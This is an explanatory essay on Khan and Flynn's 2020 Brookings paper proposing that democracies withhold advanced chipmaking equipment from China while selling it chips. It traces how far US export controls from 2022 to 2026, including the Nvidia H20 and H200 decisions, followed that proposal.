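# Khan and Flynn's case for keeping China dependent on democracies' advanced chips

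## What does it take to make advanced chips, and which countries supplied it in 2020?

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* is a short policy paper by Saif M. Khan and Carrick Flynn, then research fellows at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it in April 2020 as part of its Global China project. Khan and Flynn argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should stop selling China the machines that make advanced computer chips, but that China should still be able to buy the chips for peaceful uses. Their argument depends on some unusual facts about the chip industry, above all that few companies can build the machines.

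### Nodes

A chip is a flat piece of silicon carrying circuits of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. The industry sorts its manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, and labels them in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 14 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm. A smaller number means a newer node with more tightly packed transistors. According to Khan, Mann and Peterson's CSET survey of the industry, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), each new node fits about twice as many transistors in the same area as the one before.

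A label such as "5 nm" is no longer a physical measurement. Intel's "10 nm" chips, for example, were roughly comparable to the "7 nm" chips of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Khan and Flynn wrote as if each transistor on a 5 nm chip were 5 nm long, but this matters little because they used the numbers mainly to rank processes from old to new.

Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy. Getting the same computing from an older node takes larger chips, or more of them, and a bigger electricity bill for as long as they run. Khan and Flynn illustrated this with a model that fixes the number of transistors at 90.7 billion and, for each node, adds the cost of making them to the cost of running them for three years. For artificial intelligence, CSET's *AI Chips* put the overall penalty for using older chips at a factor of ten or more in both cost and speed. A government willing to pay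 for the power and extra silicon can still do a good deal of computing on old chips, but it gets much less for its money.

### Inside a fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that each end up holding dozens of chips. The machines inside are chipmaking equipment, which many sources call SME, short for semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

The fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a deposition tool typically lays a thin film of material over the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves matching parts of the resist. Etching tools carve the pattern into the film underneath, though for some layers the fab embeds atoms in the material instead. Cleaning tools strip off the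 leftover resist, and a polishing step flattens the surface before the next layer begins. Inspection tools check for errors throughout. Khan and colleagues count more than 1,000 steps in making a chip, which may have dozens of layers.

A fab needs all of these types of machine, so in principle a supplier of etching tools could stop production just as a supplier of lithography tools could. Lithography gets most of the attention because its machines draw the finest details, cost the most and come from the fewest companies. Two kinds of lithography matter for what follows.

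Immersion DUV machines pass deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water. In 2020 chipmakers used them for nodes from about 45 nm down to 7 nm. Only two companies sold them, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, and ASML had most of the market.

EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and chipmakers needed them to mass-produce 5 nm chips. ASML was, and still is, the only seller. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a forerunner of the Brookings paper, put the price at more than $100 million. The price has since risen to nearly $400 million for the most expensive models, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

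The ranges of immersion and EUV machines meet at 7 nm, so a fab without EUV can still make 7 nm chips. Khan and Flynn expected a ban on EUV sales to keep China from going below 7 nm.

### How few companies were left

Khan and Flynn counted the companies that could make chips at each node or a smaller one, or had plans to, as of 2019.

| Node | First mass production | Chipmakers at this node or below | Of these, Chinese |
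|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The last row counts Intel because it planned to make 5 nm chips, but only TSMC and Samsung of South Korea were already making them.

The others dropped out because of the cost. A leading fab cost more than $10 billion, and a company had to sell an enormous number of chips to earn that back before the next node arrived. Most of the cost was equipment. Khan and Flynn put its share at up to 80% of the cost of building a fab, using data from the trade association SEMI. In an endnote, they also gave the Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of 57% of a fab's capital expenses, but did not reconcile the two. IAPS gives 70 to 80%.

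The supply of machines was even more concentrated. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world market, and Khan and Flynn used Chinese toolmakers' financial reports to estimate China's share at about 2%. The 90% figure came from a 2016 US government report, but newer data support it. Khan and colleagues put the 2019 shares of the market for fab tools at 44% for American companies, 29% for Japanese companies and 23% for European ones. China had 1% of that market and 9% of the market for the simpler tools that test and package finished chips, or about 2% of the two markets combined.

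Six companies made 78% of the world's sales of chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan. They also had a lot to lose in China, which by Khan's count provided between 15% (ASML) and 30% (Applied Materials) of each company's revenue.

### China's position

Measured in wafers, Chinese companies owned 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, up from 8% in 2007, and ranked fourth behind those of South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. But this measure counts a wafer of old chips the same as a wafer of new ones. Khan and Flynn therefore calculated a quality-adjusted capacity, which counts the transistors that fabs can make each month. China's share by that measure was 3%.

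The adjustment is rough, as they admitted. They assumed that every site works entirely at the smallest node it supports, and they included nodes that a site had only planned. This probably flattered China. Its most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had just begun to make 14 nm chips, about half a decade behind the leaders, and Khan and Flynn credited it with 2.6% of the world's capacity at 16 nm and below while warning that much of this was aspirational. Nine months later Khan and colleagues put SMIC's actual output at 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2% of capacity at those nodes. (The second figure leaves out memory chips, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.)

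SMIC had a great deal of help in getting this far. From 2014 to 2018, according to OECD figures cited by Khan and Flynn, it received state subsidies worth over 40% of its revenue, against roughly 1 to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. SMIC's percentage was higher partly because the company was much smaller. In absolute terms, each of the three leaders received about as much as SMIC's $6 billion. The leaders mostly got tax breaks, while Chinese chipmakers got cheap loans and state investment, which in the past had often gone to companies that struggled to make a profit. Khan and Flynn also attributed SMIC's progress to the theft of Taiwanese intellectual property worth billions of dollars and to the hiring of perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan.

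The Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years, but very little of that money had gone into building chipmaking machines. One state fund had spent $12.7 billion by 2017, with 65% going to fabs and only 8% to equipment and materials together. The fabs then bought foreign tools, and by late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment.

This sat oddly with China's stated goals. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that the government issued in 2015, called for localisation, the replacement of imported technology with Chinese-made. A technical roadmap published that September set targets for chipmaking equipment, which CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from another Washington think tank, lists with their deadlines:

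- before 2020, Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for nodes from 90 to 32 nm, and half of the 90 nm lithography machines
- before 2025, they were to supply 30% of the equipment for nodes from 20 to 14 nm, and to produce immersion DUV machines
- before 2030, they were to produce EUV machines

China missed the first lithography target. Its main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had reportedly developed a 90 nm machine, but at the start of 2021 Chinese fabs were not yet using it for mass production. SMEE also planned to introduce an immersion machine for 28 nm by 2021 or 2022. Khan and colleagues were doubtful because it can take years to turn a working prototype into a machine that is fast, cheap and reliable enough for a fab.

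As these targets show, doing without foreign equipment was official Chinese policy years before the United States began to tighten its export controls in 2018. Critics often say that the controls pushed China to build its own machines, and they may well have pushed it harder, but they did not give China the goal.

### The tools of export control

An export control usually requires exporters to ask permission. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary association of 42 states, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each bases its national controls on that list. The American version is the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it, and a company that wants to send a listed item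 to China must apply to BIS for a licence. A licence requirement that applies to every buyer in a country is called a countrywide control.

Much depends on how officials treat licence applications. In 2020 they judged most exports to China case by case, and *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) reported that they had historically approved most of them. The stricter policy is a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to grant it. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* points out that when the press reports a ban on selling something to China, the actual policy is often a presumption of denial.

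The lists also had gaps. In October 2020 the American list covered EUV machines and some deposition tools, but Khan found no etching or inspection tools on it. Khan and Flynn wrote in their main text that the three governments already controlled lithography for 45 nm and below, but explained in an endnote that the wording did not cover the more advanced immersion DUV machines.

End-use and end-user controls forbid a product for certain purposes or certain buyers and allow it for others. In Khan and Flynn's examples, a ban on selling chips to the Chinese military is an end-user control, and a ban on selling them to anyone in China who will put them in weapons is an end-use control. Such rules don't restrict ordinary trade, but the exporter and the government have to know who the buyer really is and what it will do with the goods.

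The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations it considers a risk to American national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell them items that anyone else could buy freely, and BIS often reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In late 2020 the list had roughly 180 Chinese names, including Huawei, the maker of phones and telecoms equipment, which BIS had added in 2019.

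Huawei's listing stopped exports from the United States, but Huawei could still order chips from foreign fabs such as TSMC's. BIS closed this gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), any company that used American equipment to make chips for Huawei came under American export controls, wherever its fab was. The rule can also apply to chipmaking equipment, so a Japanese toolmaker may need a licence from Washington to ship a machine from Japan to China if it used American machines, software or chips to build it.

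## Why did Khan and Flynn want to block the machines but keep selling the chips?

Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying advanced chips but never to make its own. A country that buys its chips abroad depends on suppliers who can refuse to serve its army or secret police. Once it has its own leading fabs, it can use the chips for any purpose.

### The premises

Khan and Flynn began with the uses of advanced chips, which include artificial intelligence, 5G networks, autonomous drones, surveillance tools, and the supercomputers that help to design hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. They concluded that a country needs chips at or near the state of the art to compete in any of these, because computing on older chips is slow and expensive. This is convincing for jobs that take a huge amount of computing, such as training a large AI model, but less so for missiles, which contain so few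 chips that an army could tolerate paying several times more for each chip.

Their next premise was that the world has room for only a few leading fabs, so a Chinese fab that became a leader with state money would displace an American, Taiwanese or South Korean one. They did not think China was sure to succeed. TSMC alone was investing $34 billion in new fabs, while China's national chip fund had allocated $18.8 billion by 2018. But Chinese fabs were only about three generations behind, and Khan and Flynn worried that these fabs might catch up as the leaders found it harder to shrink transistors further.

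A ban on machines works only if China cannot replace them. In 2020 Chinese toolmakers sold a few of the dozens of types that a fab needs, and their products were too outdated for leading fabs. Khan and Flynn gave four reasons why this would not change soon:

- central planning, which puts money in the wrong places
- a shortage of engineers with the necessary experience
- the complexity of the machines
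- the head start of the established toolmakers

Khan and Flynn argued that China had built up its fabs by hiring engineers from Taiwan, but Taiwan has no significant toolmaking industry to hire from. Export controls would also make it illegal for American, Japanese and Dutch specialists to take their expertise to China. To show how complex the machines are, Flynn (2020) pointed out in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief published two months before the Brookings paper, that even ASML, with the most experienced people in the world, could not build its best machines fast enough to meet demand. Flynn added that the machines are too rare, big and expensive to steal or smuggle easily.

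The argument is weakest where it relies on China's low spending on toolmaking, which Khan and Flynn took as one more reason to expect little progress. Because China had spent so little, nobody had yet seen what a determined Chinese effort could do, and a foreign ban on machines might prompt one.

The last premise is that toolmakers, who would have to give up some of their best customers, could find other buyers. Khan and Flynn argued that the world's demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are, so if Chinese fabs shrink, fabs in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea will expand to serve the same buyers and will need machines too. As evidence, they quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that the company would ship to other customers whatever it could not ship to China. But ASML had a waiting list, and a toolmaker without one could not count on doing the same. Subsidies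 had also led Chinese fabs to buy more machines than the market alone would have justified, and those extra orders would not reappear elsewhere. Khan and Flynn accepted this as a short-term loss.

### What they proposed

Their first priority was lithography equipment that can make chips at 45 nm or below, which covers immersion DUV and EUV machines. Khan and Flynn wanted governments to stop routinely licensing these machines and to apply a presumption of denial to every buyer in China. They praised the Dutch government, which had recently declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China.

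Controls would then extend to other types of equipment and involve more countries. Germany, for example, would have to join controls on electron-beam lithography machines, and South Korea would have to join those on polishing and some etching tools. Khan and Flynn suggested joint research on semiconductors to make up for lost sales and keep the allies together.

They found foreign-owned fabs in China harder to deal with. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC all had fabs there operating at 45 nm or below. One option was to license the machines these existing fabs needed, provided their owners obeyed the rules on who could buy the chips, but to refuse machines for upgrades or new fabs.

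### Why the machines come first

Khan and Flynn would have let China buy chips for peaceful commercial purposes, but not for the military or the state's surveillance apparatus. One reason was that if democracies stopped selling chips but kept selling chipmaking machines, Chinese buyers who used to order from abroad would have to order from Chinese fabs, which would use the money and practice to improve. Without the machines, the fabs could not expand to meet that demand. Khan and Flynn therefore advised in an endnote that controls on chips might have to wait until the equipment controls had limited China's capacity.

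Flynn's brief illustrates the danger with the supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. According to Flynn, US export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for the machine, so China used its own processor, the SW26010. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it remained so for two years. Chinese processor designers gained experience, along with hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. It is unclear who manufactured the processors, but one source names SMIC, which imported much of its equipment from the United States. If that is right, American chipmaking machines helped China get around the ban on chips.

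A year and a half is a short time to design a new processor and build a supercomputer around it, so China had probably begun the work before the ban. The ban may have enlarged the market for the chip without prompting its development.

Once the equipment controls took effect, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would be the only economies left with much chipmaking capacity near the state of the art. Khan and Flynn thought these three could then agree on narrow end-use and end-user controls, and use them as leverage over China's conduct on human rights and regional security.

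### The forecast

Khan and Flynn estimated what would happen if Chinese companies lost all their fabs at 45 nm and below. They also made an estimate that covers all fabs in China and assumes the foreign-owned ones keep their machines.

| | Share of world wafer capacity | Share of quality-adjusted capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, without controls | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Chinese companies, with controls | 10.6% | 0.2% |
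| All fabs in China, without controls | 22.6% | 6.1% |
| All fabs in China, with foreign-owned fabs spared | 18.0% | 3.3% |

China's companies would keep most of their wafer capacity but hardly any of their quality-adjusted capacity, which counts transistors. Suppose, for example, that a country has an old fab that processes 70,000 wafers a month at 90 nm and a new one that processes 30,000 at 16 nm. The new fab is five nodes ahead, so if each node doubles the number of transistors in a given area, each of its wafers carries 32 times as many as a wafer from the old fab. If the transistors on an old wafer count as one unit, the old fab makes 70,000 units a month and the new fab makes 960,000. When the new fab closes, the country loses 30% of its wafer capacity and 93% of its transistor capacity.

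Khan and Flynn calculated that fabs at 45 nm and below had roughly 30% of Chinese companies' wafer capacity but produced over 90% of their transistors.

Because the quality adjustment is rough, the forecast is too. The fall from 3.0% to 0.2% includes fabs that companies have only planned, so part of it is growth that the controls would prevent. The forecast also counts every site at its best node, so it treats a site that made some chips at 28 nm and the rest at 65 nm as closing completely, even though its older production lines could keep running. The 10.6% figure was not a ceiling, because the top-priority ban left out lithography machines for older nodes and China could build more fabs for them.

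The forecast also assumes that Chinese fabs cannot maintain the machines they already have. Toolmakers repair the machines they sell, and export controls can forbid them to do so in China. Khan and Flynn expected the machines to wear out gradually without this service, though they gave no date. They argued that repair must be difficult because refurbished machines make up a large share of all equipment sales. But these sales could also be evidence against their argument, since they show that old machines can stay in use for a long time after refurbishment.

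Khan and Flynn cited Fujian Jinhua as a precedent. The Chinese chipmaker was installing equipment in a new $6 billion fab when the United States imposed strict export controls on it in 2018. American and Dutch toolmakers immediately withdrew their support staff, and the company halted operations. This shows how badly a fab needs its suppliers while it is starting up. It is weaker evidence about a company like SMIC, which had years of experience running its machines.

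The United States had also charged Fujian Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from the American memory chip maker Micron. A federal judge in San Francisco acquitted the company in February 2024, about five years after the controls had stopped the fab. The acquittal does not affect the technical point, but Chinese officials who wanted to argue against relying on foreign suppliers could cite the case as a strong example.

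### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

In October 2022 Washington departed from Khan and Flynn's plan by restricting advanced AI chips along with chipmaking equipment. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from H20 sales there in 2024. The US Commerce Department stopped the sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, but the Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. In December President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

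Supporters of these sales used an argument close to the one in Khan and Flynn's endnote. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting China off from American chips would push it to get better at making its own. According to *Ball game's over*, the Trump administration wanted to make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia's second-best chips so that they would not bother to develop rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for the H200 decision. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

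Khan had changed his position by this time. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) considered the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were then its newest. They rejected the claim that selling it would slow down Chinese chipmakers. They argued that the equipment controls kept Huawei and its Chinese competitors from making enough AI chips to meet demand, so imported chips would add to China's supply without displacing Chinese ones. Imports would not leave Chinese chipmakers short of customers either, since Beijing could reserve part of the market for them.

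Adamson and colleagues estimated that Huawei's output in 2025 would be only 1 to 4% of American production, measured in computing power. If the United States sold China no AI chips in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. If it sold China B30A chips, it would gain less than four times as much. They recommended withholding the chips and also tightening the equipment controls, above all by ending all sales of immersion DUV machines that can make advanced AI chips.

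This is a partial reversal. The 2020 endnote advised against chip controls only until equipment controls had limited China's capacity, and Khan now thought they had. In 2020, Khan and Flynn wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies while ordinary companies went on buying them. But the 2025 report has a broader aim, because it treats China's total computing power as the danger, including the computing power of commercial AI companies. End-user controls cannot limit that total, however well officials know the buyers.

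Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, applied the same reasoning to the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation. They calculated that unlimited sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least 21 times to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy or how well American companies would use features found only in the newer Blackwell chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Institute for Progress expected China to buy more than two million chips over the next year if there were no restrictions.

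China bought far fewer. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but by mid-May 2026 none of them had bought a single H200. Trump said this was "because they chose not to", though that was more Beijing's choice than theirs. In July, Chinese officials told some companies that they could have a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries came in August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without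 giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 is evidence against the theory that sales create dependence. *Ball game's over* attributes much of that refusal to Washington's handling of the H20, which was allowed, banned and allowed again within a few months. After that, it says, Chinese officials expected to lose the H200 as soon as their companies relied on it. Khan and Flynn's plan has the same problem. They wanted to use dependence as leverage, but a government that expects this can refuse the chips, even if its companies want them.

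Adamson and colleagues were closer to right when they predicted that Beijing would soon relax its restrictions because Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. Beijing did relax them in the summer of 2026, but it let in only a small part of the chips that companies wanted. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, said that it wanted temporary relief from a shortage of computing power for training AI and had not given up on self-sufficiency.

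Refusing the H200 did not make China independent either. *Ball game's over* said in June 2026 that American companies had "exactly zero" share of China's AI chip market. This was premature, given Nvidia's sales that autumn. Chinese companies were also renting American chips in data centres abroad. An analyst quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, estimated that these centres supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for data centres outside the country to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Within days Tencent warned that a future generation of its Hunyuan AI model might take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for new data centres.

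## How much of the proposal became US policy?

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Khan had helped design the rules as a government official. The controls on machines resembled the ones he and Flynn had proposed but were much narrower. The controls on chips went against the advice in the 2020 paper.

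### Where the policy came from

By 2021, several people had moved from CSET to the White House, including Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and CSET's director, Jason Matheny, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. They had orders to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and the plan was then extended to AI chips, which matched the priorities Khan and Flynn had set.

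The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former officials for a history of Biden's China policy, reports that many of his leading technology advisers had formed their ideas at institutes such as CSET. Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), is a central figure in both accounts. Khan and Flynn thank Chhabra in their acknowledgements for comments and discussions, so one of the main architects of the controls knew their argument well before taking office. Carnegie acknowledges that former officials may exaggerate their own part in events, but their career moves are documented.

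Neither history mentions the Brookings paper. Carnegie's chapter on technology cites other work by both Khan and Flynn, including Flynn's June 2020 article on lithography machines. CSET had published much the same argument before the Brookings paper, in Khan's December 2019 paper and Flynn's February 2020 brief, and did so again later in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The evidence supports crediting this group of researchers with a large influence on the policy, but it does not show that the Brookings paper made a difference beyond that of the other publications.

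The Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to hold back ASML's EUV licence in 2019, before the paper came out. In 2020 Trump's Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List and used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. Chris McGuire, who later worked on the controls at the NSC, told The Wire China that these actions had proved the government had the legal tools to cut China off.

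McGuire was then leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its 2021 report recommended export controls on China. Gregory Allen of CSIS called the commission and CSET the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. They were not wholly separate sources of the idea, because Matheny was also a commissioner.

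The socialist magazine Jacobin gave a more hostile account. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists were key players in the October 2022 decision. Longtermists believe that people today should give great moral weight to the far future, and many fear that advanced AI could ruin it. A second article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), said the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET. It described CSET as aligned with effective altruism, a movement closely tied to longtermism, and noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded CSET.

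Officials later confirmed Jacobin's claim that CSET mattered. But Jacobin inferred CSET's control from people's writings and the jobs they later held. These advisers may have driven the policy, or the president's team may have hired them because it already wanted something similar. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department also supported the controls, and Biden made the final decision.

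The charge is even weaker as an account of motives. Khan and Flynn wrote about weapons, surveillance and human rights, and said nothing about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Biden's officials talked about a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. But people with no interest in longtermism can also worry about China winning that race, and the controls were popular with both parties in Congress.

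### Which machines, and for which fabs?

Khan and Flynn proposed a threshold of 45 nm. The October 2022 rules set it at 14 or 16 nm for logic chips, which do calculations. That generation came seven years after 45 nm, so the US threshold was much less strict. By Khan and Flynn's count, it affected one Chinese chipmaker instead of eight.

Khan and Flynn would have chosen which machines to restrict by what they could do, and refused them to every buyer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added certain manufacturing items to the control list, but it also expanded controls based on what a fab would do with its equipment. A toolmaker could therefore sell some machines to a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips but not to one making 14 nm chips. Some of the restrictions were countrywide, as ChinaTalk's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars,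 Farewell My Concubine* noted, but much of the equipment trade remained open. Where the controls applied, officials adopted the presumption of denial that Khan and Flynn had recommended.

The narrower scope was deliberate. Biden told officials to be "surgical", and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the aim as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. The toolmakers also influenced the scope. According to The Wire China, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known lobbyist and sent many letters to members of Congress and federal agencies. One person familiar with the talks said that the companies had convinced officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible, and had therefore kept doing a great deal of business in China. Carnegie reports that the toolmakers were more supportive of the controls than chip companies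 because they had less business in China, but this is less plausible given how much of their revenue came from there.

Controls of this kind require officials to know what happens inside each fab. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the example of two SMIC fabs, one advanced and one older, joined by a bridge. An automated overhead track could carry wafers between them, so they were in effect a single fab, but they counted as two under the controls. Lists of companies have similar gaps. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service noted that ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory chipmaker, was still not on the Entity List and could buy American equipment. It also reported experts' claims that Huawei had made AI chips in fabs that BIS knew about but had not listed.

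A countrywide control avoids these problems because officials don't need to identify the buyer or find out what is in the next building. But it also restricts Chinese fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and household appliances, which Khan and Flynn accepted and the Biden administration was trying to avoid.

BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, partly because the older immersion machines had proved so useful. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC had made it without EUV by multi-patterning, which uses several exposures to build up a pattern too fine for a fab's lithography machine to print in one.

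The 2023 update dealt mostly with AI chips, but it also extended American control over foreign lithography machines. Normally a foreign product comes under American rules only if it contains more than a minimum share of American parts. BIS lowered that share to zero for some advanced lithography equipment.

The 2024 update applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, which closed a gap that had favoured companies with factories abroad. Until then, a toolmaker could make a machine overseas and sell it to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, as long as no American was involved in making, selling, installing or servicing it. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List, set stricter rules for 16 Chinese companies, and restricted tools that fabs use for both old and new nodes, especially those that help with multi-patterning. Exporters had to watch for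 physical links between fabs, such as the one at SMIC. These changes brought US policy closer to the 2020 proposal, but BIS was still mostly adding companies and products to lists.

The 2022 rules went further than Khan and Flynn had asked in one respect, by also restricting the parts that Chinese toolmakers need to build their own machines. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended more controls of this type. Such controls address a weakness in the original proposal, which relied on China being unable to replace foreign machines but did little to stop it from trying.

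### Repairs and foreign-owned fabs

Khan and Flynn's forecast assumed that toolmakers would stop repairing machines in China. The October 2022 rules restricted some of this work by requiring "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get permission before supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists the limits on US persons' activities as one of the four main parts of the rules.

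The Dutch and Japanese governments disagreed with Washington about whether their own nationals should be allowed to service machines in China, and their rules remained looser. An advanced fab that lost its American engineers could still get help with its Dutch and Japanese equipment. Khan and Flynn's prediction that China's stock of machines would gradually wear out has therefore not been properly tested.

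Khan and Flynn had suggested supplying existing foreign-owned fabs in China with what they needed while refusing upgrades and expansion. The Biden administration was more generous, exempting some foreign-owned fabs from certain controls and letting some companies import equipment under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment. On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. The change was to take effect on 31 December for Samsung and SK Hynix. The administration applied a similar restriction to TSMC.

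Individual licences let officials approve a spare part and refuse a new production line, as Khan and Flynn suggested. But officials can also approve every application, so the August rule allowed the government to carry out the 2020 proposal but did not require it to.

### Getting the allies to agree

The 2020 paper called for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to act together. Negotiations were slow, and in October 2022 Washington went ahead alone, at the risk that Chinese fabs would buy from Dutch and Japanese companies instead. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called the move a "down payment" to show allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost.

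The gamble partly succeeded. In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with the Dutch and Japanese national security advisers, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow the American lead.

The agreement covered less than Khan and Flynn wanted. According to CSIS, the Dutch restrictions that followed in March applied to the most advanced immersion DUV machines, specifically ASML's NXT:2000i, which can make chips at 14 nm and below. Khan and Flynn wanted to restrict every immersion machine. Washington kept asking for more, and the two allies later strengthened their controls, but never as much as it wanted. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the only sources of immersion machines.

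Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use, but that it was also clearly following the United States. Suzuki thought Tokyo could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with Washington. Khan and Flynn had imagined a partnership with shared research to make up for lost sales. The actual coalition depended more on American pressure, so each new demand risked another dispute.

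### Why Washington restricted the chips as well

Khan and Flynn had advised against chip controls until equipment controls had reduced China's capacity, but the chip controls came first. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the October rules, the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it.

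The decision followed a long argument inside the administration. An internal strategy paper had been approved by the summer of 2021, and officials had a first plan for the controls by the end of that year. According to Carnegie, the most vocal opposition came from the Treasury, led by Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, who wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They argued that Chinese AI's reliance on American technology would give the United States more leverage in later negotiations, whereas a ban would encourage Beijing to build up its own chip industry. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had similar views.

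Khan and Flynn also wanted to use China's dependence as leverage, but they expected the dependence to last because China could not make the chipmaking machines. The Treasury did not think anything would hold China back for long. That weakens its case for selling China chips, because the leverage would soon disappear as China caught up.

NSC officials cared more about the computing power China would gain in the meantime. They believed that AI abilities grow exponentially with computing power, so even a small early restriction would have large effects later. AI was one of several uses of chips in the 2020 paper, but it had become the main one for the NSC. The officials also pointed out that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so continued sales would not make China permanently dependent and would help its army and hackers develop AI sooner.

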